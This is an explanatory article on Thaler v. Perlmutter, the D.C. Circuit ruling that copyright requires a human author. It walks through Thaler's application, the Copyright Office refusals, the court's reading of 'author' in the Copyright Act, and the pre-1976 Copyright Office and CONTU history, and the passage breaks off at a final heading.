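# Thaler v. Perlmutter: the D.C. Circuit's ruling that a copyright author must be human

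## Establishing what Thaler told the Copyright Office

The United States copyright case *Thaler v. Perlmutter* began when Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist who builds artificial intelligence (AI) systems, tried to register an image titled "A Recent Entrance to Paradise". He named one of his systems, the Creativity Machine, as its sole author. The Copyright Office, the federal agency that registers copyright claims, refused the application. Thaler sued the Office and its head, Register of Copyrights Shira Perlmutter, and lost in two courts. On March 18, 2025, the Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit held that a work can have copyright only if a human first authored it, a rule that lawyers call the human-authorship requirement. The Supreme Court declined to review that ruling on March 2, 2026.

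Both courts took their facts from what Thaler had told the Office, beginning with a short application form. Understanding the ruling's scope requires starting with that form and the law that made its entries important.

### Copyright and registration

The Constitution allows Congress to promote "the Progress of Science and useful Arts" by giving authors exclusive rights in their writings for a limited time. Congress need not use all of that power. The current statute, the Copyright Act of 1976, protects "original works of authorship fixed in any tangible medium of expression". A work is fixed once it exists in some physical form, and it is original if the author did not copy it and it shows at least a little creativity. The copyright owner has the exclusive right to copy the work and to prepare new works based on it, among other rights.

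A copyright exists as soon as the work does, without an application, and under the Act it "vests initially in the author or authors of the work". It normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, but the Act does not define "author".

The Copyright Act has a special rule for works made for hire. These are works that employees create as part of their jobs, and certain kinds of commissioned work that both sides agree in writing to treat as made for hire. The employer or commissioner "is considered the author" and owns the copyright from the start. The copyright lasts 95 years from publication or 120 years from creation, whichever ends sooner.

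Registration is the Office's formal acceptance of a copyright claim. It does not create the copyright, but the Department of Justice's Supreme Court filing, *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition*, describes its practical benefits. The owner of a US work generally cannot sue for infringement until the Office has registered or refused the claim. Some money remedies may be available only if registration preceded the infringement. A certificate can also serve in court as initial evidence that the copyright is valid, leaving the other side to disprove it.

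Copyright arises without registration. Judge Beryl Howell, who heard Thaler's case in the federal district court in Washington, wrote in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2023) that a registration certificate "merely confirms that the copyright has existed all along". If the Office correctly refuses registration because the work is not the kind of thing copyright covers, then the picture never had a copyright and anyone may copy it.

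### How a refusal reaches a court

An examiner at the Office makes the first decision. An applicant who disagrees has three months to ask for reconsideration by the Registration Program, the part of the Office that examines claims. After a second refusal, the applicant can ask the Review Board, the Office's last internal level of appeal, to reconsider. The Board consists of the Register and the Office's General Counsel, or people they designate, and a third member whom the Register appoints. The Office charged $250 for a first request for reconsideration in August 2019 and $700 for a second in March 2020.

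The Board's decision is the agency's final action, and the applicant can challenge it in federal court under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on court review of federal agencies. The court sets the decision aside if it was "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion, or otherwise not in accordance with law". The judges decide for themselves what a statute means and owe the agency no deference.

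On questions of fact, the judge works from the administrative record, meaning the papers that were before the agency when it decided, and does not hold a trial. Howell quoted the standard rule that a court should have "neither more nor less information than did the agency". The agency is also limited, because it has to defend its decision on the reasons it gave at the time. A fact that would help an applicant in court is therefore of little use unless the applicant has already put it before the Office.

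### The picture and the form

The work is a two-dimensional image. IP Update's *Paradise Lost* (2022), a law firm's report on the Review Board's decision, describes it as a computer-generated landscape. Its appearance played no part in the case. The examiner told Thaler that copyright law does not consider a work's aesthetic appeal or the time and effort behind it.

The application survives in the administrative record, which government lawyers filed in court with the Department of Justice's *Notice of Filing Administrative Record* (2022). Ryan Abbott, Thaler's lawyer, certified it. These are the entries that mattered, with Thaler's first name spelled as it stands on the form:

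| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title of work | A Recent Entrance to Paradise |
| Year of completion | 2012 |
| Date of first publication | May 25, 2016 |
| Author | Creativity Machine |
| Author created | 2-D artwork, Created autonomously by machine |
| Work made for hire | Yes |
| Copyright claimant | Steven Thaler |
| Transfer statement | Ownership of the machine |

In a note accompanying the entries, Thaler described the artwork to the Office as "autonomously created by a computer algorithm running on a machine" and asked to register it "as a work-for-hire to the owner of the Creativity Machine".

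The entries are somewhat inconsistent. The employer is the author of a work made for hire, so on that theory Thaler should have named himself as the author. But he named the machine as author and himself as a claimant by transfer, which suggests that the copyright began with the machine and passed to him as its owner. On either theory, his claim rested on his relation to the machine. He did not claim anywhere on the form to have drawn, designed, selected or arranged any part of the picture.

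Thaler filed his application on November 3, 2018. That date appears in his petition to the Supreme Court and in the Review Board's letter of February 14, 2022, and the form gives it as both the "Application Date" and the date of Abbott's certification. The appeal court's opinion in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, by Millett (2025), gives the date as May 19, 2019. The error probably comes from page 43 of Brown Neri Smith & Khan's *Appellant's Appendix* (2024), the bundle of documents that Thaler's lawyers prepared for the appeal. Millett cited that page, where May 19, 2019 appears under the heading "Registration Decision Date". (Even that label is odd, since the examiner's refusal is dated August 12, 2019.) The mistake does not affect the ruling, but later accounts that rely on the opinion will repeat it.

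### Three refusals

In a letter dated August 12, 2019, the examiner wrote that the Office could not register the work "because it lacks the human authorship necessary to support a copyright claim", and cited as the reason Thaler's own statement on the form that the work was "created autonomously by machine". The examiner relied on two nineteenth-century Supreme Court decisions that tie copyright to the human mind, and did not discuss whether Thaler would own a copyright if there were one.

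Abbott asked for reconsideration in September 2019. He agreed with the examiner on the facts, writing, "It is correct that the present submission lacks traditional human authorship", but he called the rule requiring a human author unconstitutional and unsupported by statute or case law. He argued that the judges in the old decisions had not considered AI, which did not exist at the time. He also argued that although machines do not respond to financial incentives, the people who build and own them do, so protecting machine-made works would encourage investment in creative AI and produce more works for the public. He pointed to British law, which since 1988 has provided for computer-generated works with no human author and treats the person who made the necessary arrangements as the author.

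Abbott wrote that the copyright should belong to the machine's owner, because a machine has no legal personality and cannot hold property. He also mentioned that Thaler was "also the AI's user and programmer", a remark that mattered later. Abbott offered it as a reason why nobody else had a better claim to own the copyright. He did not say that Thaler had authored the picture by using or programming the machine.

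The Registration Program refused again on March 30, 2020, telling Abbott that he had "provided no evidence on sufficient creative input or intervention by a human author". This was a fairly clear sign that such evidence might have changed the outcome. Abbott supplied none in his second request, dated May 27, 2020. He repeated the concession and, almost word for word, the arguments from his first request.

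The Review Board took more than twenty months to reply, in a letter dated February 14, 2022, and signed by Perlmutter and two other members. The Board accepted Thaler's statement that the machine had made the work without any creative contribution from a person, because the Office generally accepts the facts that applicants state. Thaler could then win only by offering evidence of human authorship or by persuading the Office "to depart from a century of copyright jurisprudence", and the Board concluded that he had done neither.

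The Board's letter is much more detailed than the examiner's few paragraphs. The Board reviewed court decisions and the Office's own practice, and acknowledged that it knew of no US court that had considered whether an AI system could be an author for copyright purposes. It answered the constitutional argument by noting that Congress need not protect everything the Constitution allows it to protect. It rejected the claim that the picture was a work made for hire, mainly because a machine cannot enter into a contract. It expressly did not decide how much human involvement would make a machine-generated work eligible, because Thaler had not claimed any.

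### Why the wording decided the question

Thaler's lawyer, Abbott, told the Office that it had learned of the picture's origin only because Thaler disclosed it. The complaint that opened the lawsuit, filed by Brown Neri Smith & Khan on June 2, 2022, added that if Thaler had listed his company as the author, the Office would have registered the same image and nobody would have known. The Board had already responded to the point about dishonest applicants by warning that knowingly making a false statement of a material fact in an application is a crime, and that the Register can cancel an invalid registration.

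The complaint is probably right that the Office would have registered the work if the form had been less candid, since the Office generally believes what applicants write. But that registration would not have tested whether the law requires a human author. By stating that the machine had worked autonomously, Thaler removed any factual dispute about who did what and left only that legal question. He also gave up any chance of winning on the ground that he had done enough himself.

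Howell agreed, writing that "by design in plaintiff's framing of the registration application", the only legal question was whether copyright law protects a work that a computer generated autonomously. On August 18, 2023, she answered no and ruled for the Office, calling human authorship "a bedrock requirement of copyright". She wrote that Thaler's theories about how he had acquired the copyright, under property law or as the machine's employer, put "the cart before the horse", since there was no copyright for him to acquire.

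In his January 2023 motion for judgment, Thaler described the events differently, saying that he had "provided instructions and directed his AI to create the Work" and that the machine operated only at his direction. Howell held that these statements contradicted the administrative record and came too late. The opinion says that Thaler had consistently told the Register he "played no role" in the picture's creation. This slightly overstates the record, since neither the form nor Abbott's letters contain those words, and the letters call Thaler the machine's user. Still, the Office had twice received the concession that the work lacked traditional human authorship, and Thaler had never tried to correct it.

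### The appeal

Thaler filed his notice of appeal on October 11, 2023, and three judges heard argument on September 19, 2024. They ruled unanimously on March 18, 2025, in an opinion by Judge Patricia Millett. Bloomberg Government's *Denial of Copyright to AI ‘Author’ Affirmed by D.C. Circuit* (2025) reported that Judges Robert Wilkins and Judith Rogers joined the opinion.

The court relied on the application form here too. The judges knew that people disagree about how much AI a human author may use, and that the Office had refused some claims even where the applicant named a human author. Millett wrote that those disagreements were "neither here nor there" because Thaler had listed the Creativity Machine as the sole author, and it is undeniably a machine.

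Thaler's appeal raised three questions:

- Can a machine be an author under the Copyright Act? No, because the Act requires a human being to have authored the work in the first instance.
- Can Thaler be "considered the author" as the machine's employer? No, because a work made for hire also needs a human creator.
- Is Thaler the author in his own right, because he made and used the machine? The court did not decide, holding that he had lost the argument by not making it at the proper stage, which lawyers call waiver.

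The Office also argued that the Constitution requires a human author. The judges declined to decide that question because they had already found the requirement in the statute.

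## Testing a machine against the statute's use of "author"

The appeal court relied on the text of the Copyright Act to decide whether a machine can be an author. Congress never defined "author", so the judges looked at how the word is used throughout the Act and asked what sort of being would fit. For example, a section that gives rights to an author's widow implies that authors can marry and die. Millett found six attributes of authors this way and added a seventh point about how the Act treats machines.

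| Sign | Section | Why a machine does not fit, according to the court |
|---|---|---|
| Authors own property | 201(a) | The copyright belongs to the author from the start, and a machine cannot own it |
| Authors have a lifespan | 302 | The usual term depends on the author's death, and machines do not have "lives" |
| Authors have heirs | 203(a)(2) | A dead author's family can exercise one of the author's rights, and machines have no family |
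| Authors sign documents | 204(a) | A transfer of copyright needs a signature, which a machine has no legal capacity to give |
| Authors have a nationality and a domicile (a permanent legal home) | 104(a) | Machines have neither |
| Authors have intentions | 101 | Joint authors must intend to combine their work, and machines have no minds |
| Machines are tools | 101, 117 and others | The Act mentions machines only as things that people own and use |

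Millett concluded that humans have all the attributes on this list and machines have none. Reading "author" to mean a human therefore lets a court avoid "attributing unprecedented and mismatched meanings to common words".

Millett quoted only a few words from most of these sections of the Act, which makes up most of Title 17 of the U.S. Code. Some of the seven signs look weaker in the sections' full text.

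### What the sections require

Section 201(a) gives the copyright to the author as soon as the work exists. Millett reasoned that "an entity that cannot own property cannot be an author under the statute". If a machine were the author, nobody would own the copyright when the picture came into existence. Thaler could hardly dispute that machines cannot own property, because Abbott had told the Office so. Thaler argued instead that the machine's owner should have the copyright. But the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Ownership and Transfer*, the official text of the chapter on ownership, contains only one rule that gives a new copyright to someone who did not create the work, the rule on works made for hire. The judges held that this rule also requires a human creator.

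Millett called section 203 the Act's "inheritance provision", but it mainly lets an author who has signed away a copyright cancel the deal and take the rights back, during a five-year period that usually opens 35 years after the signing. If the author has died by then, the widow or widower and any children or grandchildren can do it instead. A machine has no such relatives, but many people have none either, and section 203(a)(2)(D) passes their right to an executor or trustee. Congress added that paragraph only in 1998, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code. Before then the section listed only family members, yet a writer who died without any was still an author. The section is good evidence that Congress had people in mind when it wrote about authors, but it does not require an author to have a family.

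The argument from signatures has a more basic problem because section 204(a) does not mention authors. A transfer must bear the signature of the "owner of the rights conveyed or such owner's duly authorized agent". The owner may be a publisher that bought the copyright from a novelist years earlier, and the novelist signs nothing when the publisher resells it. Millett quoted the words "signed by the owner" but left out the agent, though a company can sign only through an agent. The section affects authors indirectly, since the author is the first owner and so must sign the first transfer. A machine could neither sign nor appoint an agent, so its copyright could never be sold, but this is the same as the ownership problem.

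Section 101 would have given the court a better example of a provision that requires the author's own signature. It defines a "work of visual art", a narrow class that includes limited editions of up to 200 prints "signed and consecutively numbered by the author".

Section 104(a) is an odd choice as evidence about nationality, because it protects unpublished works "without regard to the nationality or domicile of the author" and so makes both irrelevant. Millett must be inferring that Congress would not have told courts to disregard something that authors do not have. That inference is fair, but section 104(a) would not have governed Thaler's picture, which he listed on the form as published in 2016.

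Under section 104(b), a published work can qualify for protection through its author's nationality or domicile, or through first publication in the United States, whoever the author is. The U.S. Code also includes, among the authors who qualify, the "sovereign authority" of a country that has a copyright treaty with the United States, meaning its government. Companies can have a domicile as well. The 1984 edition of the U.S. Copyright Office's manual of registration practice, *Compendium II*, has a heading for the "Nationality and domicile of corporations and similar organizations". Domicile therefore distinguishes machines from people and companies, but not people from companies.

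The intention sign comes from the definition of a joint work, which two or more authors prepare "with the intention that their contributions be merged" into a single whole. The definition tells a court when collaborators share one copyright, and someone who writes alone needs no such intention. But Congress presumably thought joint and solitary authors were the same sort of being, so it is a short step from "joint authors intend" to "authors can intend." The argument also depends on a claim about machines, for which the court cited nothing: "Machines lack minds and do not intend anything." It may not have needed a citation, because even a machine with real intentions would apparently not qualify as an author until the law changed. Millett wrote that if people one day build machines like Data, the android in *Star Trek*, it will be up to Congress and the Office to deal with them.

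Only the last sign, section 117, concerns machines directly. It lets the "owner or lessee of a machine" copy a computer program while maintaining or repairing that machine. This wording treats a machine as something people own, lease and repair, which suggests that it is not an author. But according to the U.S. Code notes, Congress wrote the present rules on copying programs in 1980 and those on maintenance and repair in 1998. The rules are therefore evidence of how later Congresses spoke about machines, but only weak evidence of what Congress meant by "author" in 1976.

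Millett described the machines in the Act as mechanisms that assist authors, but many of them assist audiences, such as the projectors and viewers for showing films in Section 101 and the coin-operated record players in another provision on her list. The Act defines a machine only as "one now known or later developed", without calling it a tool. That wording helps the court in a different way, because it extends the Act's rules on machines to inventions that did not exist in 1976, which surely include AI systems.

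### Calculating the term

A machine author causes the most practical trouble for the rules on duration, because each copyright must have an end date. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Duration of Copyright* explains these rules.

Suppose a person creates a work in 2020 and dies in 2050. Section 302(a) continues the copyright for 70 years after the author's death, and section 305 extends every term to the end of the calendar year, so the copyright ends on December 31, 2120.

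If a machine creates the work in 2020, there is no year of death to add 70 years to. A court might treat the day the machine is permanently switched off as its death, but software can be copied and restarted. Section 302(d) allows anyone with an interest in a copyright to record a statement that the author is "still living on a particular date". A machine's owner could file such a statement every year and extend the copyright indefinitely, although the Constitution lets Congress grant exclusive rights only for "limited Times".

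Section 302(c) offers another way, because its fixed terms of 95 years from publication or 120 from creation do not depend on anyone's death. With those terms one can do the sum for a machine:

| Work | Rule | Calculation | Last year of copyright |
|---|---|---|---|
| By a person, created in 2020; author dies in 2050 | 302(a) | 2050 + 70 | 2120 |
| By a machine, created in 2020 | 302(a) | No year of death | None can be calculated |
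| By a machine, created and published in 2020 | 302(c), if it applied | Earlier of 2020 + 95 and 2020 + 120 | 2115 |
| By a machine, created in 2020 and never published | 302(c), if it applied | 2020 + 120 | 2140 |
| "A Recent Entrance to Paradise", created in 2012 and published in 2016 | 302(c), if it applied | Earlier of 2016 + 95 and 2012 + 120 | 2111 |

Millett wrote that the fixed terms approximate "how long a human might live". They are closer to a human life plus 70 years, as the small gap between 2115 and 2120 suggests. The obstacle to applying them to a machine's work is that section 302(c) covers only anonymous works, pseudonymous works and works made for hire. A work that a machine creates under its own name fits none of these categories unless the machine counts as somebody's employee. Thaler therefore needed to fit his picture into one of the three, and he claimed on his form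 that it was made for hire.

### Why no single sign decides the case

Some human authors lack one of the attributes on Millett's list. She addressed this, writing that "An author need not have children, nor a domicile, nor a conventional signature." None of the provisions sets a condition that every author must meet.

Millett's best example is married women in nineteenth-century America. A body of law called coverture generally barred them from owning property, but they still wrote books that qualified for copyright. She cited *Belford, Clarke & Co. v. Scribner*, an 1892 case about the copying of a book by a Mrs. Terhune. The Supreme Court recognized Terhune as the book's author even though she could not own the copyright.

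The example is in tension with Millett's earlier sentence that an entity unable to own property cannot be an author. The two do not strictly contradict each other, because she was writing about the current Act and the married women lived under older statutes. But the example shows that a work's author and its owner can be different, which is roughly what Thaler proposed when he named the machine as author and himself as owner. The law withheld only one capacity from Mrs. Terhune, and only while she was married. Unlike the Creativity Machine, she could form intentions and leave heirs, and her life would end on a particular date.

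Under this argument, a court reads the Act as a whole and looks for the meaning of "author" that fits the most provisions with the least strain. A childless writer makes one part of section 203 irrelevant but causes no difficulty elsewhere, whereas a machine causes difficulty in nearly every section that mentions an author. Millett concluded that the text, "taken as a whole, is best read as making humanity a necessary condition". Being human is the only necessary condition, and the seven signs are evidence that the Act requires it.

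The provisions on ownership and duration are the strongest evidence that an author must be human, because every copyright needs an initial owner and an end date. The provisions on family and intention apply only in some cases, but it is hard to imagine that Congress had anything but people in mind when it wrote them. The statute's treatment of machines is useful background. The provisions on signatures and nationality add little, given what sections 204(a) and 104(a) require.

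The signs also overlap. A machine cannot own property, sign a contract or have a domicile, all because the law does not recognize it as a person. If Congress gave AI systems legal personality, all three objections could disappear. A company already has legal personality and can do all three, but it has no lifespan or widow. So the list mixes evidence that an author must be a legal person with evidence that an author must be human. The court needed the second kind for its broader conclusion. That evidence comes mainly from the sections on death and family and, to some extent, from the one on intention.

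The cumulative argument is still persuasive because wherever Congress expected a claimant who would not fit the ordinary rule, it wrote another rule, and it wrote none for machines. Section 203 does not apply to works made for hire, so its provisions for an author's grandchildren never have to be applied to a company. Section 302(c) gives those works a fixed term, because a company may never die. The definition of a work of visual art excludes them too. Section 304, which covers copyrights from before 1978, gives renewal rights to an author's widow, widower, children or next of kin, which is why the Department of Justice cited it in the Supreme Court. But it also has a separate renewal rule for works that employers and corporate bodies had copyrighted. Section 104(b) even mentions stateless people, who have no nationality.

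### Putting "machine" in place of "author"

Thaler's reading began with the 2023 Merriam-Webster definition of "author", which includes "one that originates or creates something". The Creativity Machine had, by his account, created a picture. Millett answered that interpreting a statute takes more than "finding a sympathetic dictionary definition", and that a court must determine how Congress used the word in this law.

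Her answer is sound, and she could have added that Thaler's dictionary appeared 47 years after the Act. She could also have added that its definition is so broad that, on its own, it would count a bird that builds a nest as an author. Such a definition shows that English speakers can call a machine an author without misusing the word, but not whether Congress gave machines copyrights.

Millett tested Thaler's reading by replacing "author" with "machine" in other parts of the Act. Courts presume that a word has the same meaning throughout a statute, so if a machine can be an author in section 201, it should also be able to be one elsewhere. The substitution produced references to a machine's "children", "widow", "domicile" and "nationality", and raised difficult questions about when a machine lives and dies. She wrote that the Act "makes no sense if an 'author' is not a human being".

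The definitions in section 101 make the results stranger than she showed. Whether someone is an author's "widow" or "widower" depends on the law of the author's last permanent home. To apply that definition to a machine, one would have to find out whom it had married, where its permanent home was and when it died, and then apply the marriage law of that place. A person's "children" are that person's offspring and any children the person legally adopted.

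Millett also wrote that "machine" would come to mean both an author and a tool that authors use, which is less convincing. Nothing odd follows if one machine makes a picture and a technician repairs another, or even the same one. The word "person" already covers both authors and the people hired to assist them, and nobody finds it confusing.

More seriously, the test gives equally absurd results for companies. A company can't have a widow any more than a machine can, yet the Act treats an employer, including a company, as the author of a work made for hire. If absurd results were enough to rule out machines as authors, they should rule out companies too. The court avoided this conclusion by reasoning that an employer is only "considered" the author, in place of the human who created the work.

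### Thaler's replies

After losing the appeal, Thaler took his reading of the text to the Supreme Court. Abbott's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (October 2025) argued that the Act "explicitly permits nonhuman authorship" and that the Office was adding words Congress never wrote. Four months later, Abbott's *Reply Brief in Support of Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* supported this argument with several definitions that Millett's opinion does not discuss.

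The definition of an "anonymous work", the first in the Act, is the one that attracted attention. A work is anonymous if "no natural person is identified as author" on its "copies or phonorecords". A natural person is a human being, as opposed to a company, and a phonorecord is an object that holds recorded sound, such as a disc or tape. In *"Anonymous Work" and the AI Author Fight* (2026), the law professor Dennis Crouch explained the puzzle of why Congress would define a category of works for which no natural person is identified if every author had to be a natural person. Abbott argued that Congress chose words broad enough to cover authors who are not human. If it had meant only people who hide their names, he argued, it could have said so.

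When Abbott quoted the definition, he replaced the words "on the copies or phonorecords" with an ellipsis. Those words resolve most of the puzzle because they make the definition a rule about what is printed on a book or record. A novel with no name on its title page is anonymous even if everyone knows who wrote it. Congress needed the category because the copyright term is normally measured from the author's death. If nobody knows who the author is, nobody can find out when the author died, so section 302(c) counts from publication or creation instead.

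The rest of section 302(c) confirms that an anonymous work is supposed to have a mortal author. If the Office's records later reveal who the author is, the term changes to the ordinary one, based on that author's life. The copyright in a novel published anonymously in 2020 would last until the end of 2115, but if a registration names the writer, who then dies in 2050, it lasts until the end of 2120. If the records revealed that the author was a machine, the term would depend on a death that never happens. Section 409(3) also supports this reading, because an application to register an anonymous work must still give the author's "nationality or domicile". Section 409(3) is better evidence for the court than section 104(a), under which nationality does not matter.

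Abbott's argument has some force. If "author" always meant a human, the word "natural" would be unnecessary in the definition of an anonymous work, and Congress could have referred to works on which no author is identified. The drafters evidently thought that copies might name another kind of author, most likely a company. Section 201(e) has a similar phrase, "individual author", which would also be redundant if all authors were individuals. But the Act has a specific rule for companies and none for machines. The definition of an anonymous work also only classifies works that already qualify under section 102(a) as "original works of authorship", and the dispute was over whether a machine's picture qualifies.

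Abbott added that the fixed terms in section 302(c) are "untethered from the life of a natural person" and apply to works that have no human author. He is right that calculating these terms requires no date of death, but his claim that they apply to works without a human author assumes what Thaler had to prove. A court can apply a fixed term to a work whose human author is unnamed, or to one that an employee created, without accepting that a work can exist with no human author.

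His strongest textual point concerns the definition of a "United States work", which helps decide who must go to the Office before suing for infringement. Abbott quoted it as covering works whose authors are "legal entities with headquarters in" the United States. Here too his ellipsis left out an important limit, that those words apply only "in the case of an audiovisual work", such as a film. For a still picture like Thaler's, the authors must be nationals, domiciliaries or habitual residents of the country. Even with that limit, the definition is a problem for Millett. She wrote that Congress had taken care not to let the bare word "author" stand for anything other than a human, but here Congress used it for legal entities. The court could answer that film companies are authors only because of the rule on works made for hire, which the definition takes for granted. This is probably right,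 but it means her account of the drafting is too neat. The definition doesn't help the Creativity Machine, which is not a legal entity.

Abbott's broadest reply challenged the whole method. He wrote that it is "unremarkable" that parts of the Act refer to lifespans and heirs, because most authors in the past were people and Congress wrote with them in mind. He is right that rules for human authors do not logically exclude other kinds, and no section of the Act states that a machine cannot be an author.

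Copyright exists only where Congress has granted it, a principle that Millett traced to the Supreme Court's 1834 decision in *Wheaton v. Peters*. Thaler therefore needed statutory words that included machines, and it was not enough that none excluded them. Congress did provide for future technology elsewhere in the statute. Under section 101, a copy can hold a work by "any method now known or later developed", and Congress used the same phrase for machines and devices. It wrote nothing so open-ended about authors. Whether Congress left machines out deliberately or had never thought about them is unclear from the text alone.

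## Checking what "author" meant when Congress passed the 1976 Act

For her second argument, Millett looked beyond the text to what officials had taken "author" to mean before Congress passed the 1976 Act. The previous copyright statute, from 1909, also used the word, and the Copyright Office had applied that statute for decades. If an agency has long read a word one way and Congress reuses the word in a new statute without redefining it, courts may infer that Congress knew of the agency's reading and meant to keep it.

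Millett took this rule from *Sackett v. Environmental Protection Agency*, a 2023 Supreme Court decision, and quoted its main condition: courts draw the inference "when a term's meaning was well-settled". The condition is demanding. In *Sackett* the agency argued that Congress had adopted its view of which wetlands the Clean Water Act covers, and the Court refused to infer it. The Department of Justice repeated Millett's argument to the Supreme Court but relied on a different precedent, *Bragdon v. Abbott* (1998). It argued that Congress intended authorship "to be construed in accordance with pre-existing regulatory interpretations". (The Abbott in that title is not Thaler's lawyer.)

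With either precedent, the argument depends on how settled the human meaning of "author" was in October 1976, when the Act became law.

### The Register's "crucial question"

The earliest document Millett cited is the Register's annual report for the fiscal year ending in June 1965, which the Office published in 1966. The Register wrote that "difficult questions of authorship are emerging" as computers became more sophisticated, and that the "crucial question" appeared to be whether a work was "basically one of human authorship, with the computer merely being an assisting instrument". Millett's quotation stops there, but the Department of Justice also quoted the other half of the question, whether the traditional elements of authorship were "actually conceived and executed not by man but by a machine".

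The Register had identified the issue that would decide a claim, but in this passage he did not say what the Office would do with a work that a machine had conceived and executed. The Department of Justice drew that conclusion itself, telling the Supreme Court that such a work "would be ineligible". Abbott dismissed the passage as "the musings of a former Register of Copyrights". He also misquoted it by inserting "must be", which makes the Register seem to require that a machine do the conceiving and executing.

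None of them cited the U.S. Copyright Office's *Annual Report of the Examining Division* (1965), the staff document on which the Register's passage was apparently based. It comes closer to stating a rule. The examiners reported that in past years someone had applied to register a musical composition created by computer, and that they had now received claims for an abstract drawing and several compilations that were the "work" of computers. They said they could not refuse a work merely because a computer had played some part in it, since a typewriter is also a machine and a typed manuscript can have copyright.

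But the examiners also predicted that many applicants would not reveal how a work was made, and that the Office would then register works it would have refused had it known. This prediction makes sense only if the examiners already thought the Office should refuse some works because a computer had created them. It supports the court better than the Register's more cautious version does.

The examiners also helped write the new statute. The Librarian of Congress sent Congress a revision bill in July 1964, after nine years of work by the Office, and members of the Examining Division contributed to the 1965 redraft. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Sixty-Ninth Annual Report of the Register of Copyrights* (1966), the Office's representatives then attended 51 executive sessions where a House subcommittee reviewed the bill issue by issue. So the people who thought that a machine's work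 lacked an author were close to the drafting, which is a more direct link to Congress than any Millett mentioned. But Congress did not pass the Act for another ten years, and it is unclear whether anyone raised computer authorship in the subcommittee's sessions.

The Office was less sure about works that people leave to chance. In the same 1966 report, the Register described "aleatory music", in which a composer gives performers general instructions and the pitch and rhythm are accidental. The Office wondered whether some of these pieces were the "writing of an author" at all, although people had written the instructions and would play the notes. Officials evidently thought an author needed some control over the result, but they had not worked out how much.

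### The "human agent" in the staff manual

Millett wrote that the Office "formally adopted the human authorship requirement in 1973", when it "updated its regulations". She was referring to the first edition of the Compendium, the Office's manual of registration practice. Under that edition, nothing could be the "writing of an author" unless it owed its "origin to a human agent". This is the clearest official statement of the requirement from before 1976. Unlike the Register's question, it is a rule, and its wording is broad enough to exclude machines, although neither Millett nor the Department of Justice quoted any passage from that edition that mentions machines.

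The Compendium is not a regulation, however. A federal agency normally makes a regulation by publishing a proposal, taking public comments and issuing a final text that has the force of law. The Department of Justice, which was defending Millett's ruling, called the Compendium "guidance". In his reply, Abbott used that description to argue that the Office had based its requirement on "nonbinding agency materials".

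The U.S. Copyright Office had described the manual even more modestly in the preface to an earlier version, the *Compendium of Copyright Office Practices* (1967), calling it a general guide "intended primarily for the use of the staff". The preface warned that the manual was not a book of "rules" and that its practices were subject to "constant review and modification". In 1973 the "human agent" sentence was in the part on Class G, the category for works of art, which the Office had not yet written in 1967.

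Millett's mistake about the manual's status weakens the inference but does not defeat it, because Congress can know of an informal practice and approve of it. When an agency proposes a regulation, the affected industries can object, and legislators are more likely to hear about it. Legislators could easily have missed a sentence in the works-of-art part of a staff manual that was three years old when the Act passed.

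Later editions are consistent with the first. In 1984 the Office wrote that a work "must owe its origin to a human being". The current edition, from 2021, adds an explicit rule against registering works that a machine or "mere mechanical process" produces randomly or automatically, with no creative input from a person. These editions show that the Office kept its view under the new Act, but they postdate the Act and so can't show what Congress knew when it passed it.

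### What CONTU had considered by 1976

Millett's other main evidence came from the National Commission on New Technological Uses of Copyrighted Works (CONTU). Congress created the commission in 1974, while still working on the revision bill, to study photocopying and computers. Its members came from government, universities and the private sector.

Congress's reason for creating CONTU is awkward for the court. By 1967 it was clear that the bills before Congress did not deal directly with computers, and that a proper study would, in CONTU's words, "seriously delay" an urgent reform, so Senator John McClellan proposed a separate commission. The first chapter of CONTU's *Final Report* lists the effects of computers on the "authorship, distribution, and use of copyrighted works" among the open problems. Congress specifically told the commissioners to study "the creation of new works by the application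 or intervention of such automatic systems". A legislature may order a study of a well-understood rule to decide whether to change it, but it's hard to see why Congress would have given CONTU this assignment if it had thought that the law on computers and authorship needed no further attention.

Millett relied on the published summaries of five CONTU meetings, held between November 1975 and June 1976. She wrote that no member at any of them suggested that computers were authors "rather than tools used by authors". The members' silence may mean only that they had not yet reached the subject. The November 1975 meeting was only the commission's second, and CONTU lists the witness there, a computer specialist from the National Bureau of Standards, as "supplying background information". The question belonged to the commission's subcommittee on new works. According to CONTU, the full commission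 considered that subcommittee's report on November 18 and 19, 1976, about a month after the Act became law.

### The "inert instrument"

Millett quoted the best-known passage from the chapter on new works in CONTU's 1978 *Final Report*, in which the commissioners saw "no reasonable basis for considering that a computer in any way contributes authorship". They wrote that a computer, like a camera or a typewriter, is "an inert instrument" that works only when a person activates it, directly or indirectly, and then does only what it is directed to do.

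She did not quote the preceding sentence, in which the commissioners explained that computers able to create works independently, which they called "artificial intelligence", had "not yet come to pass". They added that this might be "too speculative to consider at this time", citing a February 1978 letter from John McCarthy, who directed Stanford University's AI laboratory. Their description of computers as inert was therefore a finding about the machines of the 1970s. It doesn't settle what should happen if a computer makes a picture on its own, as Thaler told the Office his machine had done.

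Another sentence in the chapter would have supported Millett's argument better. The commissioners wrote that a work's eligibility depends on "at least minimal human creative effort at the time the work is produced", and not on the device. That is a statement about the law, so its truth doesn't depend on how capable computers become. A footnote describes how the Office was applying the same idea to music composed with a computer. Examiners asked applicants for specific information about the music's authorship, and registered it only if the applicant had "exercised sufficient control over the production of the work". This is the most concrete evidence that the Office followed its manual in practice, although it dates from 1978.

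The commissioners concluded that "existing statute and case law adequately cover any questions involved" and that Congress did not need to act. But they wrote that changes in computing could not be "predicted with any certainty" and asked Congress and the Office to keep watching how computers affected the creation of works.

Others later questioned the comparison with a typewriter. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, doubted in a 1986 report that a programmed computer is inert in the way other tools are. CONTU had cited a British government committee's 1977 conclusions as agreeing with its own, but in 1988 Parliament enacted the rule on computer-generated works without a human author that Abbott mentioned to the Copyright Office. These doubts came too late to be evidence of what Congress meant in 1976, but they suggest that CONTU's factual premise became weaker within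 about ten years.

Millett's chronology ends with a 1980 amendment. CONTU had recommended changes to the rules on computer programs, and *Testimony of Arthur J. Levine Before the House of Representatives* records its former executive director's support for legislation to carry out its recommendations. Congress rewrote the section on programs but did not change the provisions on authorship. Millett inferred from this that Congress agreed with CONTU about authors. It probably did, since CONTU had advised that no change was necessary. But the amendment is weak evidence of what a different Congress meant in 1976.

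### Was the meaning settled?

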